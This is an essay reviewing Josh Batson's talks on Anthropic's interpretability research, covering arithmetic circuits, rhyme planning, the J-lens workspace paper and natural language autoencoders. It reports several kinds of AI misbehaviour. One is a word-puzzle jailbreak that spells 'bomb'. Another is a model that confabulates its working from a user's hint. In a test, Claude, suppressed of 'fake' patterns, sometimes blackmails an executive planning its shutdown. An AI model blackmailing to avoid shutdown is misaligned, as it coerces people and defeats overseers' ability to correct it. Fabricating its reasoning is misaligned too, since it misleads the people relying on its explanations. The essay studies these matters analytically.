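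Batson told this part at Stanford with obvious pleasure. He could not make sense of another text that activated the feature, a jumble of numbers, so he pasted it into Claude, which identified it as a table of astronomical measurements. The observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted almost 39 minutes, so the next number should end in 5. He called the reuse of one small piece of arithmetic in such different places a "pretty moving example" of generalisation. The feature tracks the underlying sum, even though it seems on the surface merely to match patterns, so it is arguably better evidence against the first statement than against the second.

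The addition result is weaker evidence against the second statement than the lecture implies. The paper itself calls the parallel paths heuristics, and it cites earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single coherent algorithm. The example does show that several crude methods can combine to give an exact answer. That is stronger evidence against "shallow and simple" than against "heuristics", and it covers only sums of two-digit numbers.

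### How the model describes its own arithmetic

The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do in school. When the researchers traced the answer "95" in this longer conversation, they found the same features for rough size and last digits as before, and no sign of the method the model described.

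Batson explained the mismatch most fully in *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), an episode of the Lawfare podcast. During training, a model may read that something happened in 1971 and something else 17 years later, and it has to predict the year without writing out any working. It therefore learns some way of adding in one go. It learns to explain addition separately, from the many texts in which people describe carrying the one, so nothing in this process forces the explanation to match the method.

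His spoken account of the method gives the right general idea but is less precise than the paper's. He told Frazier that at least three paths run at the same time, which matches the research, but the numbers in his example are inconsistent. He starts with 21 plus 56 as "80ish" and ends with a total of 96.

At Stanford he added a case in which the written explanation is more misleading. A user asks for a calculation that involves a cosine the model can't work out, and suggests that the answer is 4. The last step is to multiply by 5, so the model divides 4 by 5 and presents 0.8 as the value of the cosine. The written working looks like ordinary mathematics, and only the graph shows that it started from the user's hint. Batson described this as the model "lying to you". The paper's term, confabulation, is safer because the graph shows where the number came from but not an intention to deceive.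 Batson conceded that the team could see which strategy the model had used but had not worked out why it used that one. He suspected that attention plays a large part.

### The couplet that ends in "rabbit"

For the third statement, the researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, choosing the most likely token each time, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this couplet to distinguish improvising, where a model picks a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, from planning, where it settles on the rhyme first and writes the rest of the line to fit.

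Batson told Frazier that he had "commissioned" this case because he expected the model to improvise, going word by word and looking for a rhyming animal at the end. The paper gives the same starting hypothesis. Since the team was looking for improvisation, it is less likely that they read planning into the graph because they hoped to find it.

In the graph, the important features are on the newline token, before the second line begins. There, features for rhymes with "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later help produce the last word. A second graph, for the word "like", suggests that they also influence the middle of the line by promoting features for comparisons such as "like a".

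The researchers tested this by changing the features at the newline. When the line was already written up to "starving", the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81 per cent and "habit" 19 per cent. Suppressing the "rabbit" features lowered "rabbit" to 2 per cent and raised "habit" to 95 per cent. When only "His hunger was" had been written, the same change made the model drop the comparison to a rabbit and continue with "a powerful habit".

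In the fullest test, the model rewrote the entire second line 500 times for each condition. Without intervention, 34 per cent of the lines ended in "habit", 34 per cent in "it" and 22 per cent in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", its share fell to 2 per cent, but "habit" also fell, to 26 per cent, while "it" rose to 44 per cent. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", 73 per cent of the lines ended in "green".

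These numbers complicate Batson's podcast account, in which the researchers turn off "rabbit" and the model writes a new line ending in "habit". That happened when the first three words of the line were already fixed. When the model was free to write the whole line, suppressing the planned word removed it but did not make the runner-up more likely.

The researchers pushed the features to many times their normal strength, and a hard enough push towards "green" could make the model write "green" whether it plans or not. The best reply to this objection is that the same push had an effect only at the newline token. The model also wrote lines that led up to the new word, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across a random sample of 25 poems, it ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70 per cent of cases. One of the lines the paper lists as a success ends in "hare",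 which suggests that the feature represents some of the meaning of "rabbit" as well as the word.

The most important fact Batson left out, both at Stanford and on the podcast, is that the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan, and the paper leaves both possibilities open. Batson called the result a "smoking gun" at Stanford, though on the podcast he limited the claim to "at least in this poetry context".

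### Rhyme planning in other models

Later studies have looked for the same behaviour in open models, with mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. In the larger models tested, with 8 to 14 billion weights, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme. According to the paper, the success rate is inflated because this was tried only on couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly. Even the 14-billion-weight model rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time.

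They conclude that the Qwen models plan forward but not backward, meaning they prepare a rhyme in advance but don't work back from it to choose the words before it. However, changing the rhyme features also altered some of those earlier words, which doesn't entirely fit this conclusion. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the detailed evidence of working backward is the graph for "like", which comes from a single couplet.

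Models of similar size can also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, when a rhyme is still to come, but not on the newline after the second. Changing the model's activations at the first newline can change the rhyme. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature, but it is not active on newlines, and changing activations there does not redirect the rhyme. Llama may instead use the last word of the first line, or may not select a rhyme until later.

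Such comparisons depend on what counts as a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where researchers can read off the coming rhyme from places that cause it. To show that a place causes the rhyme, researchers have to replace its activations with ones from a text heading for a different rhyme and check whether the output changes accordingly. The Haiku experiments changed only selected features rather than the whole set of activations, but they also tested for a cause, and the output did change accordingly.

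Of the three findings, the third therefore most directly challenges the statement Batson paired it with. Claude 3.5 Haiku still outputs one token at a time, but at the newline it can already be preparing a word that comes seven words later. This is easier to find in rhyme, because the first line narrows down the ending so early. A line of verse can't establish Batson's broader claim at Stanford that models often think "quite far" ahead.

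## How Batson explains the research to a general audience

Batson explains interpretability to outsiders mostly by analogy. On the Lawfare podcast in May 2025, he warned Frazier that he would use a lot of analogies, since the details of the arithmetic wouldn't mean much to most listeners. Many of his analogies come from biology and medicine, which are close to his old field.

### Grown, not built

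People write every line of an ordinary program, so an engineer can step through the code to find out why it did something. Batson told Frazier that a trained model is closer to something grown. He compared it to a horse that stops for no obvious reason and can only whinny when the rider asks why. At Stanford, he described the architecture as a scaffold and the training data as food, with the model growing towards the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as a plant grows towards the sun. Developers can inspect the scaffold, but they have no real access to how the model grew on it.

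Batson would rather study a finished language model as a biologist studies an organism, by working out how the complicated product of a long process does what it does. Some other researchers write about the "physics" of language models and treat them as dynamical systems during training. In *Interpretability*, the abstract of an August lecture, Batson (2026) wrote that a network with random starting weights does resemble a physical system, which mathematicians can model with random matrices, but that a trained network is full of accidents left over from its history, as living things are.

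Anthropic chooses the data and the loss and then trains the model to act as an assistant, though the word "grown" can suggest that nobody chose the result. Batson gave Frazier an example. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, work by getting the model to start a harmful answer, so Anthropic trains Claude on examples in which the assistant breaks off mid-sentence. The comparison with biology also understates how much researchers can see. They can record everything in a model and then run it again with one thing changed, which no biologist can do with a cell.

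### The microscope

Frazier asked how the team had come to invent a "microscope" for models. Batson accepted the word but noted that it is a metaphor for a tool that extracts meaningful patterns of activation. The metaphor helps explain why having all the numbers isn't enough, since a concept is a pattern across many neurons and picking it out takes an instrument.

A microscope magnifies what is already on the slide, but in circuit tracing researchers study a trained substitute for the model, and some of what they see there depends on their own choices. The microscope metaphor also leaves out the best evidence, which comes from changing the model rather than looking at it. Batson describes those experiments with a neuroscience comparison instead, and talks about jamming the "rabbit" feature off.

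### Willow bark and aspirin

Batson uses aspirin to explain why anyone should study how models work. People can chew willow bark for a headache without knowing why it helps, but once chemists have found the compound responsible, they can make it without growing trees, and they can make related drugs. Similarly, someone who knows how a model gets an answer can predict where it will fail, instead of trying it on everything and guessing. His example was the old charge that models are "stochastic parrots" that repeat their training data with some noise. Correct answers alone can't settle whether that charge is true.

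In his Stanford lecture, Batson describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to small programming errors, such as division by zero, in many programming languages. When the researchers suppressed it, the model treated faulty code as if it had no bug. When they switched it on, the model produced an error report as if there were a bug.

The history of aspirin is less helpful to his argument. (Willow bark contains a chemical relative of aspirin, not aspirin itself.) Bayer began selling the drug in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it works until 1971. People benefited for seven decades from an isolated compound whose mechanism nobody understood. Features may be at a similar stage, since researchers can switch one on and get a reliable effect without knowing how the rest of the model uses it.

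### Too many fingers

Image models used to draw hands with six or seven fingers. Newer ones draw five, but Batson told his Stanford audience that developers fixed this without working out where the extra fingers came from. He worries that such fixes push faults to the edge of a model's abilities. Most ordinary uses would then go well, and people would have handed decisions over to the model, but nobody could check the cases where it still goes wrong.

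He paired this with a fault in Claude that anyone can spot. On 29 February 2024, someone asked Claude what day tomorrow was. It answered 1 March, then denied that 2024 was a leap year, then correctly gave 2028 as the next leap year after 2024.

The finger example illustrates the worry well but isn't evidence for it. Batson didn't point to any hidden fault that remains in the newer image models, and better training may have removed the cause even though nobody identified it. Fingers are also unusually easy to check because they can be counted, while many of the tasks people give language models have no agreed answer to check against.

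### Serena Williams misses a shot

Frazier asked Batson to separate interpretability from explainability, and Batson used the tennis player Serena Williams as an example. When she misses a shot, a commentator might say that she was distracted or had an injury last week. That explanation makes sense to the audience, but it needn't be causally correct. An interpretation would describe the physical process: where she stepped, how her knee moved, that she swung a little low, and which muscle fibres contracted too slowly because she hadn't eaten.

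This prepares the listener for the finding that Claude describes school arithmetic while doing something else. The example makes the two accounts seem more opposed than they are. Distraction may have caused the miss by affecting the knee and the swing. A coach would probably find that more useful to know than a list of muscle fibres, which can be correct without helping anyone decide what to change.

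### Judges, human and artificial

Frazier, a legal scholar, applied the distinction to courts. The law treats a judge's written reasons as the real ones, although hunger or a grudge against Texans may have influenced the decision. Batson agreed that AI has the same problem. A model can explain a decision as plausibly as anyone, but the explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached that decision.

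He thought models were easier to check, though, because investigators can give the same model the same case many times. They can change one fact and see whether the decision changes. They can also remove inadmissible evidence, which a human judge or jury can only try to ignore. In an invented example, a model recommends prison in 62 of 100 runs when the defendant comes from Texas and in 48 of 100 when he comes from Ohio. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty, so the investigators would have good reason to suspect that the state matters.

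None of this requires looking inside the model. The test shows that a fact made a difference in one case, but not why. It can also miss a bias that works through substitutes, since an input without the word "Texas" may still include a Houston address.

Batson next suggested splitting the work between two models. The first writes a statement of the facts, and the second decides the case from that text alone, so people can read everything that passes between them. He acknowledged that if the first model were biased against Texans, it could describe them in less flattering terms, and the second could pick up the bias from that description.

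He also mentioned that asking a model the same question a hundred times and taking the most common answer had greatly improved results in mathematics. If each run is right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the runs make their mistakes independently, a majority of eleven is right about 92 per cent of the time. If the runs share a bias, their mistakes are not independent, because they tend to make the same ones.

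His last proposal is that an outsider should find a human judge's written ruling at least as reasonable as one from a group of AI systems. This fits badly with the rest of his argument, because it would test the quality of the written opinion, and he had just argued that a good written opinion may not give the real reason for a decision. The test might still be worth doing, because a higher court can check whether a stated reason is sound whatever the judge's private motives were.

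### Human words for models

Batson often describes models in words that normally apply to people. On the podcast, he discussed a jailbreak that sets a word puzzle whose initials spell "bomb" and then asks how to make one. In his telling, the model "didn't even know" what it was about to say until the word had left its mouth, and then it kept going, like a person who has said something embarrassing. The researchers found that the model put the letters together only in its final layers. Features for harmful requests became active once the word was in the text, and they grew stronger as the answer went on, until they outweighed the tendency to continue. Batson's version gets the order of events right, but it adds surprise and embarrassment, for which he gave no evidence.

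Some of the words Batson uses to describe models have a definite meaning. When he says the model was "thinking about" a rabbit, he means that certain features were active and that changing them changed the line the model wrote. "Know" and "realise" are harder to define in this way.

The argument over such language grew in July 2026, when Gurnee, Lindsey and other colleagues of Batson's at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many other systems can use. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It resembles the logit lens, but it multiplies the residual stream by a correcting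 matrix before turning it into scores for tokens:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The derivative measures how much a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts. For each token, the result gives the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point. J-space is their name for the space built from a few of these directions at a time.

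Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space along the way. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6. In another test, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed all the active J-space contents, Claude remained fluent but lost almost all of its multi-step reasoning.

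Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explained this to the public in more human terms. When a pattern is active in Claude, a word is "on its mind". After Claude failed to keep a forbidden thought out of its J-space, "damn" often appeared there, as though Claude were recognising its own lapse. A week later, a Hugging Face user, dlouapre, responded with *J-Space* (2026), subtitled "Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?". He had already heard the claim about reading a model's thoughts several times, and now consciousness was in the headlines too.

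Anthropic also invited experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The replies are largely favourable but contain some of the most precise criticism. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that Claude has a set of representations it can report and reason with, but they are not yet convinced that these form one connected system, as "workspace" suggests. Gurnee and colleagues had found that J-space directions influence unusually many parts of the model. But the J-lens selects directions for their effect on later output, so it would tend to find influential ones even if each worked in its own way. The four also distinguish access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, from subjective experience, about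 which they remain very uncertain.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, go further than Anthropic in some respects. They think the puzzle of subjective experience will dissolve once scientists understand how the brain processes conscious information. They still urge caution about parallels with the human mind, because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

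Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, cared more about whether the tool works. He found the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing, but thought the comparison with a global workspace was the least interesting claim. He expects the J-lens to suggest useful hypotheses but also to raise many false alarms. His team repeated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because the team made a mistake or because the model is weaker.

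Gurnee and colleagues address much of this in their qualifications. They take no position on subjective experience and do not claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. Their lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token, they cannot make sense of some of its readings, and they do not consider it sufficient for catching a misaligned model. Anthropic's public version also has a disclaimer about consciousness near the start and a longer one at the end, so the headlines went beyond it. Anthropic is less careful there about reliability, telling readers that if they ask Claude what it is thinking about, "it will tell you what's in the J-space". According to Butlin and his co-authors, when researchers injected a concept and asked Claude to report it, Claude named the right one in a majority of trials. That is a good result, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Anthropic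 makes to the public.

### The forecast of May 2025

Frazier asked how far the field had come, and Batson said it was in elementary school. He expected it to advance quickly, partly because researchers now use the models to help. Two years earlier, his team had been studying a model with one layer. A year after that, they had a map of concepts inside a large model, and by 2025 they could trace steps in a small commercial one. He thought the field made as much progress in nine months to a year as most fields make in ten years.

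Batson's actual prediction was more modest. He said that in "a year or two" (two years would end in May 2027), there would be "some traction" on questions people would want answered about an AI judge: which parts of the input caused a decision, where in training the decision came from, what values the model was applying, and whether researchers could adjust those values. He expected this work to sit alongside other methods, such as talking to the model.

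The first test came after eleven months. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, with Batson among the co-authors, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns a list of activations $h$ into a paragraph of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training minimises

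$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\|^2,$$

where AV is the copy that writes and AR the copy that rebuilds. The finished versions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The generated paragraphs suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Batson had asked where in training a behaviour comes from, and his colleagues found the source of this one. The case is the clearest support for his forecast, although the tool supplied only the clue and people had to find the data.

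Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which overstates what it does. The paragraphs it produces sometimes contain false details, such as a king whom the original text never mentions, and the training objective doesn't require them to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means. In Batson's tennis example, such a paragraph is closer to the commentator's account than to the account of knees and muscle fibres.

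The workspace research supports the forecast on values. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never blackmailed him, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes did blackmail him. This is close to what Batson meant by the fingers, since the model behaved well on a case people checked, but for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. Nanda cautions that suppressing those patterns may also stop the model from writing the words, which could by itself change its behaviour, though he still expects some real effect.

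Gurnee and colleagues also adjusted a model's values directly. They trained it only on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles. The model then behaved less dishonestly in tasks even without interruptions, and removing the concepts that the training had added to its J-space largely undid the improvement.

Claims about what causes a decision have weaker support. Gurnee and colleagues do not know what determines whether a concept enters the J-space. Nanda distinguishes finding the variables a model uses from finding the algorithm that computes them, and he says the J-lens finds variables. Attribution graphs were meant to find the algorithm. Since 2025, Anthropic's researchers have moved on to much larger models, as Batson expected, but partly with tools that explain less of the process. The tools are improving quickly. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey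 (2026) had a version of the lens that discards the noisiest readings and more reliably finds intermediate steps of reasoning, which they presented in *Circuits Updates* as a preliminary result.

In a lecture in August 2026, Batson said his team has found many phenomena and linked some of them to particular parts of a model, but "we lack a strong theory" of why the data, the model and the training method produce them. This doesn't contradict the forecast, since researchers can make progress on particular questions without a general theory. But his comparison with ten years of progress in other fields looks doubtful, because a mature science could predict some of these structures before finding them.

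The team's change of direction in December 2026 is mixed evidence for Batson's account of the field's progress. One reason Lindsey gave was that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour, including attacks by its models on real computer systems, where much depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A company wouldn't rely on a method for that if it had made no progress. But the team also stopped treating a complete account of a model's mechanisms as its main goal. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Batson had told Frazier that nobody needs to "solve" interpretability, any more than biology or medicine, so the change doesn't contradict his forecast. However, the steady progress he described, from a one-layer model to a step-by-step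 account of the largest ones, is no longer the team's main plan.
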